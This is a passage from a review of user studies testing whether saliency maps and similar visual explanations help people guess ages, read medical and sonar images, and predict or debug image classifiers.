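Participants in the HIVE studies valued explanations more than these results justify. They said they would switch to an AI without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as recognising birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving.

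### Guessing ages from faces

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people estimate ages. The experiment randomly assigned 1,058 online participants to 13 conditions of about 83 people each, and each person guessed the ages of about ten faces.

The AI's estimates came from a Wide ResNet, a variant of the ResNet design. Some participants saw only the estimate, while others also saw one of three maps:

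- The first kind came from the same network as the estimate and mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the mouth and nose.
- The second kind came from a network that had learned from altered photographs, in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- The third kind had random blobs near the edge of the picture and did not depend on the photograph at all.

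All three appeared with the same network's estimates, so any difference between these groups had to come from the maps or from chance. The table shows how far, on average, the guesses were from the true age.

| Shown with the face | Mean error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| AI's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and map from the same network | 8.0 |
| Estimate and map from the network misled by the background | 8.5 |
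| Estimate and random map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from an AI introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |

The AI's estimate clearly helped, but adding a map to the estimate made no significant difference. The best map reduced the error by 0.4 years, and so did giving the AI a name and a friendly picture. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year between two conditions, so a large benefit is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a few months.

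The random maps did little harm, unlike the misplaced boxes on the chocolate moulds, because people could find the face without them. People also did not readily blame the AI for the bad maps. The random maps still averaged 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the network's own maps. Neither kind of bad map significantly changed how closely people followed the AI's estimates. One participant wrote that the AI had done poorly at recognising the face, but went along with its age estimates because they sounded mostly right.

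Participants who saw the good maps reported looking at the marked wrinkles but could not use them to improve their guesses. Chu and colleagues suggest that extensive training might change this. Their participants received only a short guide to reading the maps.

One result doesn't fit the idea that people already know where to look on a face. Participants in another condition saw a collection of maps before the task and read which areas of a face matter most, with a reminder at every photograph. They never saw the AI's estimate or a map of the face they were judging. Their error was 1.2 years smaller than that of people without help, while seeing the AI's estimate reduced error by 1.8 years. Maps of the individual faces without an estimate had only small effects that were not significant. A general rule about where to look may be easier to use than a new map for every face, or the reminders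 may have made people take more care.

### When the image itself is ambiguous

An image can also be hard to classify because it lacks the information needed to identify it. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) included handwritten digits that had missing strokes or looked like two digits at once, such as a 4 that could also be a 9.

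The 659 participants saw the AI's answer either with no explanation or with one of three styles, which the researchers called inductive, deductive and abductive. The study also varied whether the AI was right and whether it was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran the network several times with random parts switched off and checked how much its answers varied.

Participants relied mainly on the digit. But inductive explanations, which argue from particular cases, made them rely too much on the AI, persuading them even when it was wrong. The effects of the other two styles varied with the AI's uncertainty. These results are about styles of explanation, not saliency maps in particular, so they cannot show whether saliency maps make people agree with uncertain predictions.

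The ambiguous digits still illustrate a limit of saliency maps. For the digit that could be a 4 or a 9, a map might highlight the gap at the top, where the two differ. But the viewer can already see that the gap is half closed, and highlighting it doesn't show which digit the writer meant. The highlight might also make the AI's answer seem better supported than it is.

### Classifying from the highlighted part alone

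People who can see the whole image may do well whatever the map marks. In *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) therefore showed participants only the most important 5% of each image. Participants saw a class name for one second, then the image segment, and decided whether the two matched.

The 60 photographs showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). The attribution methods Grad-CAM and XRAI selected segments that explained the decisions of a ResNet-152. XRAI uses edges in the image to divide it into regions, then ranks the regions by how much their pixels contributed to the model's answer. For comparison, the researchers used segments based either on where an earlier group of 25 people had looked or on the areas those people had outlined as important.

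Two experiments had 24 participants each. In the first, wrong names could come from any other class, so people could rule out "desert" for a dark square without knowing it was a computer screen. In the second, the wrong name was always that of a similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table gives the percentage error rates for this harder version.

| Source of the segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
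|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| What people outlined | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

XRAI did better than Grad-CAM for objects but worse for indoor scenes. For landscapes, the difference was not significant. Both methods explained the same answers from the same network, so the choice of method alone made a segment easy or hard to recognise.

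The segments each method selected may explain these results. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often selected the lower part of the building and its surroundings, leaving the more distinctive top hidden. XRAI's regions followed the edges of single objects, which suited buildings but not rooms. In rooms, XRAI picked chair seats, table legs and windows, which can appear in both offices and dining rooms, whereas Grad-CAM tended to include the dishes on a dining table.

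This ranking may depend on how much of the image is visible. When the researchers gave the segments to the network, it could not recognise any indoor scene from 5% of the image, even with five guesses. As they uncovered more of the image, XRAI became the best source for indoor scenes at about 25%. People saw only the 5% segments, so nobody knows whether their ranking would also have reversed.

The experiments test how informative the areas selected by a map are, not whether the map helps someone who can see the whole image. Measuring whether it helps would have required a condition without a map, in which people saw the whole photograph instead of 5% of it. They would obviously have recognised a complete lighthouse more easily than a fragment. Müller, Thoß and colleagues therefore present the work as basic research and do not claim that the maps help. Developers could still use the method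 to discard maps that select uninformative areas, and then test the others by showing people intact images with and without them.

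## Experts reading medical and sonar images

A radiologist reading a mammogram has to notice that something is there, decide what it is and judge how serious it is. A saliency map shows only a location, so it is mainly relevant to the first of these tasks.

A sonar operator searching the seabed for mines also has to spot an object first and then tell whether it is a mine or a rock of similar size. A highlight can shorten the search, but the operator still has to interpret the shape of the echo. Müller's review contains one sonar study, by Richard and colleagues (2023), and six studies with medical images, so most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine.

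Clinical tasks with the same name can be hard at different steps. Doctors grade both diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and glioma, a type of brain tumour. The grade of retinopathy depends largely on which small lesions the eye contains, so a reader who overlooks one may choose the wrong grade. A glioma is usually easy to see on a scan, but readers have to infer its grade from its appearance. A saliency map should therefore help more with grading retinopathy than with grading glioma.

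### Diseased and healthy retinas

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested ten ophthalmologists, five of them generalists, on 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The ophthalmologists read the images without help, with an AI's severity grade, or with the grade and a heatmap. According to a summary by Ophthalmology 360, the readers detected 79% of the cases of moderate or worse disease without help, 88% with the grade and 89% with both, so nearly all of the gain came from the grade.

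The heatmap made more difference to the exact grade. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, an abstract from an earlier stage of the project, reports on nine readers and 1,804 images. When disease was present, these readers chose the right grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the AI's grade, and 61.5% with both the grade and the map. The map added about half as much accuracy as the AI's grade had. It was most useful when the AI was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when an eye had signs that readers often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. Readers could easily overlook something in these cases, so the map can still improve grading by helping them find it.

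Readers were less accurate on healthy eyes when they had the heatmap. The only possible error on a healthy eye is to report disease, so they overdiagnosed more often with the heatmap. As in the terrain searches, highlights on false alarms probably made harmless spots look suspicious. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), the system drew up to 12 boxes on each image. The researchers warned the ophthalmologists that some boxes could contain healthy tissue, because the system also drew them on healthy eyes that it had misclassified.

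Overdiagnosis in the study by Sayres and colleagues was limited, since specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom readers correctly cleared, stayed high in all three conditions. But even a small drop in specificity can matter in screening, where most people are healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have moderate or worse disease. If sensitivity rises from 88% to 89%, readers find one more of them. If the heatmap also led readers to call 1% more of the other 900 diseased (a hypothetical figure), nine more people would have an unnecessary follow-up. Studies therefore need to report results for healthy and diseased patients separately.

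One way to reduce the risk is to let readers switch the assistance off. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that the system Sayres and colleagues tested had this option. The readers were slower with assistance at first and became faster with practice.

### When the lesion is already in view

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to distinguish glioblastoma, the highest grade of glioma, from the two grades below it on up to 25 brain scans. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's grade, answered again, saw a colour map and gave a final answer. Comparing these answers separates the effect of the AI's grade from the effect of adding the map.

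The neurosurgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's grade, and to 88.5% when they also saw the saliency map. Only the first increase was significant. The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans, about the same as the neurosurgeons with both kinds of help.

The researchers also counted how often participants were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong. These counts give the following percentages of correct answers:

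| Help | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 56.2 |
| AI's grade | 91.3 | 47.2 |
| AI's grade and map | 91.9 | 48.3 |

Seeing the AI's grade led the neurosurgeons to correct 36 mistakes and make 8 new ones. A map that exposed bad advice could have helped them reverse those 8, but when the AI was wrong, they got only one more decision right with the map than without it. The 89 decisions concern just three scans, so maps might still expose other errors. The neurosurgeons may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given twice, which would make any effect of the map look smaller.

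Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the maps marking regions without giving any reasons, context or description of clinical features that would help a doctor recognise a wrong grade. Before each map appeared, participants said whether they wanted to check it, and two thirds of them said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. Participants were more likely to want the map when they disagreed with the AI.

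In a 2020 experiment, published in 2023, four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions were in category 4 of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, meaning they were suspicious enough for a biopsy. The researchers had cropped each image around the lesion, so the radiologists didn't have to search for it. The radiologists first saw a heatmap and then the AI's classification and certainty, and could revise their answer after each.

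The heatmap alone brought no significant improvement. When radiologists changed an answer because of it, 55% of the changes were wrong, compared with 37% in the researchers' comparison. When the radiologists had all the information, their accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.8%. The AI, a ResNet50, was right on only about 73% of the lesions, so radiologists with AI help did better than either alone. But no radiologist saw the classification without the heatmap, and they may have postponed some changes because they knew more information was coming.

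The heatmaps mostly marked the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked at features such as asymmetry. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive at first but later used them to judge the quality of a prediction. They said that a prediction with 70–80% certainty and a plausible heatmap could change their minds. A map may therefore make the AI's answer more persuasive even if it gives the reader no diagnostic information.

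The difference between finding and grading can appear within a single reading. Radiologists who stage cancer with the TNM system assess the primary tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread to other organs. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists said in interviews that one type of explanation was partly useful for checking whether the AI had recognised a lesion correctly, but too shallow to show how the AI had turned the lesions into a stage. The interviews recorded the radiologists' opinions, so they don't show that anyone detected more lesions.

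### How closely computed maps match lesions

A saliency map can help a reader find a lesion only if it marks the lesion. Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays with ten common conditions, such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that all seven located the conditions less accurately than clinicians did.

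A common measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU). If $M$ is the area marked by the map and $L$ is the area that experts have outlined as the lesion, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and it falls sharply when the sizes differ. If a round blob 3 cm across is centred on a round nodule 1 cm across, the IoU is only 1/9, or 0.11, even though the blob shows the reader where the nodule is. Another measure, the pointing game, depends only on whether the map's highest value lies inside the lesion. It suits search tasks better, while IoU is more relevant when a reader uses the map to judge how far a lesion extends.

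How well a heatmap matches the lesions also depends on the network and the heatmap method. Researchers tested ten methods on three networks, using retinal photographs with every lesion outlined. Scores for agreement between the heatmaps and the outlines ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Grad-CAM on a VGG16 network scored highest.

A newer system did much better on lung scans. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and the lesions that radiologists had outlined on 912 images. If a map and a lesion are the same size, an IoU of 0.72 means that about 84% of the lesion lies inside the map. In the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest value falls inside the lesion, the score was 91%. The researchers counted only three to five cases in which the map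 missed a lesion or marked it too weakly, mostly nodules that were smaller than 3 mm or had low contrast. This count is compatible with the pointing game score if maps in the other 9% of cases usually covered the lesion but were brightest beside it.

This doesn't show that attribution methods have improved that much since 2022, because the images, diseases and networks also differ. The few misses are the cases where a reader most needs help, since small, faint nodules are the easiest to overlook.

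Three radiologists in the same study read the scans first without the maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. However, they had already seen each scan by then, and they never saw the AI's diagnosis without a map.

### Boxes and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Other chest X-ray experiments give clearer evidence that marking the image can help physicians more than AI advice alone. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians correct advice with or without a mark on the image and told them it came from either an AI or a radiologist. Physicians were most accurate with marked advice that they were told came from an AI. The advice was always correct, so the experiment did not test how a mark affects physicians when the advice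 is wrong.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) compared two groups of radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Both groups received predictions from the same AI, but only one group also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct for images with and without lesions, was 79.1% with predictions alone and 83.8% with heatmaps as well. This is what we would expect if maps help experts find things.

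In an experiment carried out in 2022 and published in 2024, a simulated AI advised 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and then received the AI's diagnoses, six correct and two wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation put boxes on the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. A global explanation showed a typical X-ray with the same diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

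The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| AI advice | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

When the advice was correct, the boxes gave a significant advantage, which was largest for findings that physicians often missed. For a rib fracture, 64% identified it with a box, against 46% with the typical X-ray. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For a collapsed right lung, both groups reached 97%. A box seems to help most when the finding is hard to see, though a group already at 97% also has little room to improve.

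The physicians accepted most of the wrong advice with either explanation. They did 2.5 points worse with boxes, which was not a significant difference, but the standard error was about 4 points, so the experiment could have missed a disadvantage as large as 10 points. The boxes may have done some harm, because physicians who saw them spent about four seconds less on the advice and came to agree with the AI sooner, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this simple trust, meaning relying on advice without verifying it.

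Boxes were better than typical images when the advice was correct. However, no group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much either one helped with diagnosis.

### Heatmaps beside deliberately wrong advice

Pesapane and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mammography, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and finally with the advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had shifted the AI's BI-RADS category by one step in 30% of cases without telling the radiologists.

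In half of these cases, the radiologists saw the advice before making their own judgement. They followed the wrong advice 36.1% of the time when it appeared alone and 17.8% when it came with a heatmap. In the other half, they judged the image first and then saw the advice. They changed their answer towards the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases without a heatmap and 17.2% with one. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with the advice and heatmaps.

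If the heatmaps caused the improvement, they helped radiologists reject the AI's bad advice about which category to choose, a task closer to grading than to finding. But the readings with heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had more experience with the AI's mistakes. Some might have followed the AI less even without heatmaps.

The heatmaps in this experiment may have made the altered advice easier to spot than a network's real errors would be. The researchers created the errors by changing the advice, but the heatmaps still showed where the network had looked when it reached its original answer. A radiologist could therefore see a harmless-looking map beside an exaggerated category and notice the mismatch. When a network makes its own mistake, the map shows the area that led to it, and so may support it.

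The sample of six readers was also small, as in much of this literature. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, from a search that ended in November 2025. They gave every study with fewer than ten clinicians a high risk of bias, whatever its other strengths. By that rule, the mammogram study would have a high risk of bias despite its 200 mammograms, because more images cannot show how other radiologists would respond.

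Ud Din and colleagues found that saliency maps and similar explanations were linked to better opinions among clinicians more often than to clear effects on their decisions. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts were linked to improvements in both. In the experiment with 220 physicians, however, boxes worked better than example images when the advice was correct. An example image may help a reader compare diagnoses, but it does not show where a hairline fracture is.

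### Which readers benefit, and from which display

Less experienced readers often gain more from AI advice. In the glioma study, residents and fellows improved more with the AI's grade than attending neurosurgeons did. In the breast-lesion experiment, the two most senior of the four radiologists improved least. Neither result shows that less experienced readers gain more from the saliency map itself.

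Pesapane and colleagues report that heatmaps had a larger effect on junior readers. When the least experienced group saw wrong advice first, they followed it in 41.7% of cases without a heatmap and 20.0% with one. The most experienced group followed it in 30.0% of cases without a heatmap and about one in six with one. Each group had only two radiologists, so personal habits could explain the difference.

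The chest X-ray experiment was larger, with 220 physicians, and its results were more complicated. When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical images only if the AI stated high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it stated low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed the non-radiologists, and that radiologists were sceptical of typical images shown with low confidence.

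Box size could also explain this result. To imitate a real system, the researchers drew tight boxes for high confidence and looser ones for low confidence. A non-radiologist may need a tight box because a loose one leaves several unfamiliar structures to interpret, whereas a radiologist can search a loose box and recognise the lesion. If so, the right level of detail depends on the reader's expertise. Showing the same confidence with both kinds of box would test this.

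Medical images can also make a map harder to use because one scan can contain many images. Participants in the glioma study saw each tumour in four types of MRI image. Each was a three-dimensional volume with its own colour map, which they viewed as a video. They had to scroll through the slices and compare the maps as well as the scans. On average, they rated the maps' agreement with their own judgement at 6.1 out of 10, and their ratings of each map varied widely. A small box on a flat X-ray is much easier to understand, which could account for part of the difference between the glioma and chest X-ray results.

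### Do finding and grading explain the mixed results?

The distinction predicts most of these results, but its effect is hard to separate from that of map quality. Jin and colleagues chose their attribution method from 16 candidates because it was the most faithful to the network, so an unfaithful map is not the most obvious reason for the null effect. But the moderate ratings suggest that the network may sometimes have relied on areas irrelevant to the grade. The neurosurgeons may have gained nothing because they had already seen the tumour, because the map marked the wrong part of it, or both.

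Overreliance explains the overdiagnosis of healthy retinas better than the distinction does. It also fits the quick agreement with boxes on chest X-rays. But it can't be a general effect of maps. In the glioma study, participants agreed with the AI in 86.8% of decisions before seeing the map and 87.2% after. Perhaps a map increases agreement only when it marks something the reader hadn't noticed and can't easily dismiss, such as a faint spot on a retina. A neurosurgeon who has already examined a large tumour won't find a new suspicious area on the map.

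Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same AI advice with three displays: no highlight, a computed map, and an outline of the lesion drawn by radiologists. If the outline helped and the map didn't, the map's errors would be the likely reason it failed. If neither helped, readers would not need to be shown the location. To measure overreliance, researchers could also include healthy scans on which the AI wrongly reports disease, and show them with no highlight, the computed map, or an outline around a harmless structure. If readers made more false diagnoses with the highlights than with the advice alone, the highlights would have made the AI's error more convincing.

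## Predicting what the AI will do and finding its faults

Saliency maps have a better chance of helping in AI-focused tasks because they show which area of an image influenced the AI. That area is part of the answer for a developer who wonders whether a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, but at best a clue for a neurosurgeon grading a tumour.

Saliency maps supply more of the answer in some tasks than in others. To notice that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, a person mainly has to see that the map marks an odd place. Predicting the classifier's answer for a new image is harder, because the person must know what the classifier responds to in the marked area and how much weight that has relative to the rest of the image. Explaining why a classifier confuses two similar classes is harder still if the maps for both classes mark the same body part. The results of Colin and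 colleagues fit this order. Maps improved performance a lot on the husky and wolf task, less on the leaf task and not at all on the fox task.

### Recommending a faulty classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's answers and saliency maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for three of the classifiers:

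| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Had learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a classifier whose top layer the researchers had reset to untrained values, and one tested on breeds it had not been trained on. In these two cases and the wrong-label case, they relied mainly on the classifier's wrong answers, not the maps.

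The maps could hardly have revealed the wrong labels. The researchers compared maps of the same training image from a network that had learned the correct label and one that had learned a wrong label. The two maps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

Saliency maps should be most useful for detecting a classifier that relies on the background, because it can give the right answer as long as the usual background is there. Most participants said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the classifier. An odd map seems to give people less reason to reject a classifier than a wrong answer does.

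Adebayo and colleagues report no ratings from people who saw the AI's answers without maps, so we can't tell how much the maps affected ratings. They point out that participants may have relied on the answers because they could judge dog breeds themselves. People who know little about the images might pay more attention to the maps.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

A later experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group without explanations and tested whether it helps to know what fault to look for. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The faulty classifiers relied on a spurious signal, a feature that accompanies a class in the training images but has no real connection with it. The researchers told one group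 of participants about possible spurious signals but not the other.

Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the experiment tested TCAV, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user specifies, and a display of the training images that most influenced the answer. The table gives the median ratings, with a dagger marking statistically significant results. The significance tests compared means, so a result can be significant even where the medians are equal.

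| Shown with the predictions | Sound classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 3† | 4† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3† | 3 | 2† |
| Influential training images | 3† | 3† | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, since a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The only participants who rejected the faulty classifier were those who had TCAV and knew about the possible signals. But people without an explanation gave it a 4, so the maps made people somewhat more cautious. A median of 3 might not keep a faulty classifier off the market, but it could prompt someone to test it further.

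Computer tests without participants show why an unknown fault is hard to find. The researchers trained networks to sort X-rays of hands into age groups, after pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed more than 85% of its answers to "pre-puberty". The faulty networks' maps marked the tag when it was in the image. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without it, where there is no tag for the map to mark.

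The maps also tended to mark the tag for networks that did not rely on it. A mark on the tag therefore does not prove a fault, but it gives the engineer a reason to cover the tag and see whether the network's answer changes. The maps did not reveal a third signal, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Other faults come from what the training images leave out. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained one face-recognition network on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased networks on sets that showed either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces only from the front. Forty participants each compared maps from these networks in 32 trials.

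When the missing poses were of dark-skinned faces, participants chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, which is about chance. When they were of light-skinned faces, participants chose the biased network 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than the fair one. A saliency map can highlight the eyes or chin, but it can't show that a pose was missing from the training images. Although the study is recent, its networks were convolutional, like those in the older experiments.

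### Predicting the answer for a new image

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi and colleagues had 64 people predict whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging. The network was right about six photographs, missed the animal in four, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other four.

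Among participants who saw saliency maps, 83.9% of the features they named as important to the network were ones a map can mark, compared with 54.6% among those who saw no maps. Maps had a much smaller effect on predictions. Participants with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's results, compared with 55.1% for those without, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045).

The researchers report that people with maps predicted 43.8% of the missed animals and 49.2% of the false reports. The other figures below are calculated from these two and the averages over all participants.

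| Network's result | Without maps (% predicted) | With maps (% predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 79 | 80 |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 45 | 49 |
| Missed the animal | 30 | 44 |

Almost all of the gain came on photographs the network got wrong, especially those where it missed the animal. This is surprising because the example maps for missed animals marked hardly anything. Perhaps an almost empty map is still informative, because it shows that the network found little evidence for a cat. But the pattern might not hold for other images, since there were only four photographs of each kind of error. The researchers also warn against comparing the kinds of result, because they had not fully balanced the order of the photographs.

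Even with maps, participants predicted fewer of the animals the network missed than they would have by guessing, because they overestimated the network. Across all conditions, they expected it to be right in 67.3% of their predictions, but it was right about only 42.9% of the photographs.

### Expecting the AI to see what we see

Belief projection is the assumption that what is easy for the viewer is also easy for the AI. Someone who can tell a barn from a flagpole at a glance will expect a classifier to do so too. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations correct this assumption.

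The 631 participants each saw about 150 images and chose which of two classes a ResNet-50 network had assigned to each image. The network was wrong on two thirds of the images. Someone who knew the true class of every image and assumed the network was always right would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors.

The 76 participants without explanations came close to this pattern. They predicted 85% of the network's correct answers but only 33% of its errors. Another 66 people saw saliency maps and four example images that the researchers' program had selected as helpful. They predicted 79% of the correct answers and 44% of the errors. Their overall score was 55.0%, compared with 49.8% for the group without explanations.

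Much of this gain came from people trusting the network less overall. Without explanations, people expected the network to be right on 85% of the images it got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a gap of 18 points. With explanations, they expected it to be right on 79% and 56%, so the gap grew only to 23 points. Trusting the network less improves people's scores when two thirds of its answers are wrong. If they reacted the same way to a network that was right more than about 64% of the time, the explanations would lower their scores.

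These figures combine the effects of maps and examples. When Yang and colleagues compared all the conditions with maps to all those without, maps again helped people predict the AI's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. With well-chosen examples, people predicted more of the correct answers but not significantly more of the errors.

Participants predicted more of the network's correct answers and fewer of its errors when the classes were more familiar, as rated by seven other people. Belief projection implies this pattern. Maps weakened both tendencies, so general doubt does not fully explain their effect.

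In one example, the network classified a barn as a flagpole, and the saliency map highlighted the weathervane more than the building. Anyone who knows what barns look like can see that a weathervane is an odd feature to recognise one by. But someone who can't tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier can't judge whether a highlighted ear is a reasonable feature for identifying the breed.

Participants in this experiment saw the map for the same image on which they had to predict the AI's answer, so a mark on the weathervane could give away the answer "flagpole". Alqaraawi and colleagues set a harder test of understanding, because they showed maps only for the example images.

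### What happens when part of the image disappears

A single map also doesn't show how the marked areas combine to affect the network's score. If a map marks a goldfinch's head and wing equally strongly, the network may need both to identify the bird, or either may be enough. Covering the wing would lower the score sharply in the first case but hardly change it in the second.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and searched for small regions that alone preserved at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for 80% of the photographs, and some photographs contained several such regions in different places.

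The researchers then showed 60 students two partly covered versions of an image and asked which would get the higher score. Students who had a Grad-CAM map of the full image averaged 5.3 correct answers out of 10, and those who had a map from another method, I-GOS, averaged 5.4, barely better than guessing. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right.

A third group saw a graph of several sufficient regions, with the network's confidence for each region and for smaller versions of it with patches removed. These students answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly. The graph lists confidences for partly covered images, which is very close to what the questions ask for, so the result shows that people can use this information, but not that they understand the network better in general.

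### A detector that relies on the same places as people

A map also adds little if people can guess which areas the AI relies on. This may explain the results of Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*. Their 68 participants judged Yolo-v5s, a detector from 2020 that draws boxes around vehicles in driving scenes. Participants searched for vehicles themselves only at the start, without any aid, to give the researchers a baseline. The experiment is therefore evidence about understanding a detector, not about target detection.

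Participants then clicked on every vehicle they expected the detector to find and every other object they expected it to mistake for a vehicle. They also judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output. In a training phase, they next viewed 32 images with coloured boxes showing the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. Some participants could also switch to a saliency map. Everyone then repeated the two prediction tasks with new images.

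After training, people predicted more of the false alarms and judged the effect of covered parts more accurately. They did not get better at predicting which vehicles the detector would find. None of these results depended on whether people had seen maps. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects, so a small benefit of the maps remains possible.

Participants marked more objects after training, which may explain part of their improvement on false alarms. The score was the share of the detector's false alarms that a participant had marked, and this share tends to rise when people mark more objects.

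The eye-tracking data suggest that the saliency maps added nothing because people were already looking at the areas that mattered to the detector. Qi and colleagues made gaze heatmaps from the prediction tasks and erased the most-viewed areas of each image step by step, while recording how the detector's confidence changed. They did the same with the computed saliency maps. The gaze heatmaps identified the areas that mattered to the detector about as well as the saliency maps did.

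The maps could not help much with missed vehicles either, which are the errors that matter most in driving, because such maps typically mark nothing for an object that the detector didn't report.

At first, participants expected the detector to perform much as they had in their own search. Training weakened this belief projection. But their new expectations were no closer to the detector's real performance, which suggests that it is easier to learn that an AI differs from us than to learn how.

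### Adding what the network recognised

Some tasks require people to know both where in an image the network is responding and what it is responding to. Fel, Picard and colleagues developed a way to add this second kind of information to the map in *CRAFT* (2022). Their program takes all images that the network assigned to a class, including those it misclassified, cuts them into crops, and looks for patterns that recur in the network's responses to the crops.

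Let each row of the matrix $A$ hold the activations of one layer for one crop. The program approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices without negative numbers:

$$A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of activations that tend to occur together. The matrix $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. The concepts have no names, but to identify one, a user can look at the crops that contain the most of it. If they all show snow, the concept is probably snow. To measure how important a concept is, the program varies its amount at random and records how much the network's output changes. An attribution method then marks where the concept occurs in a given image.

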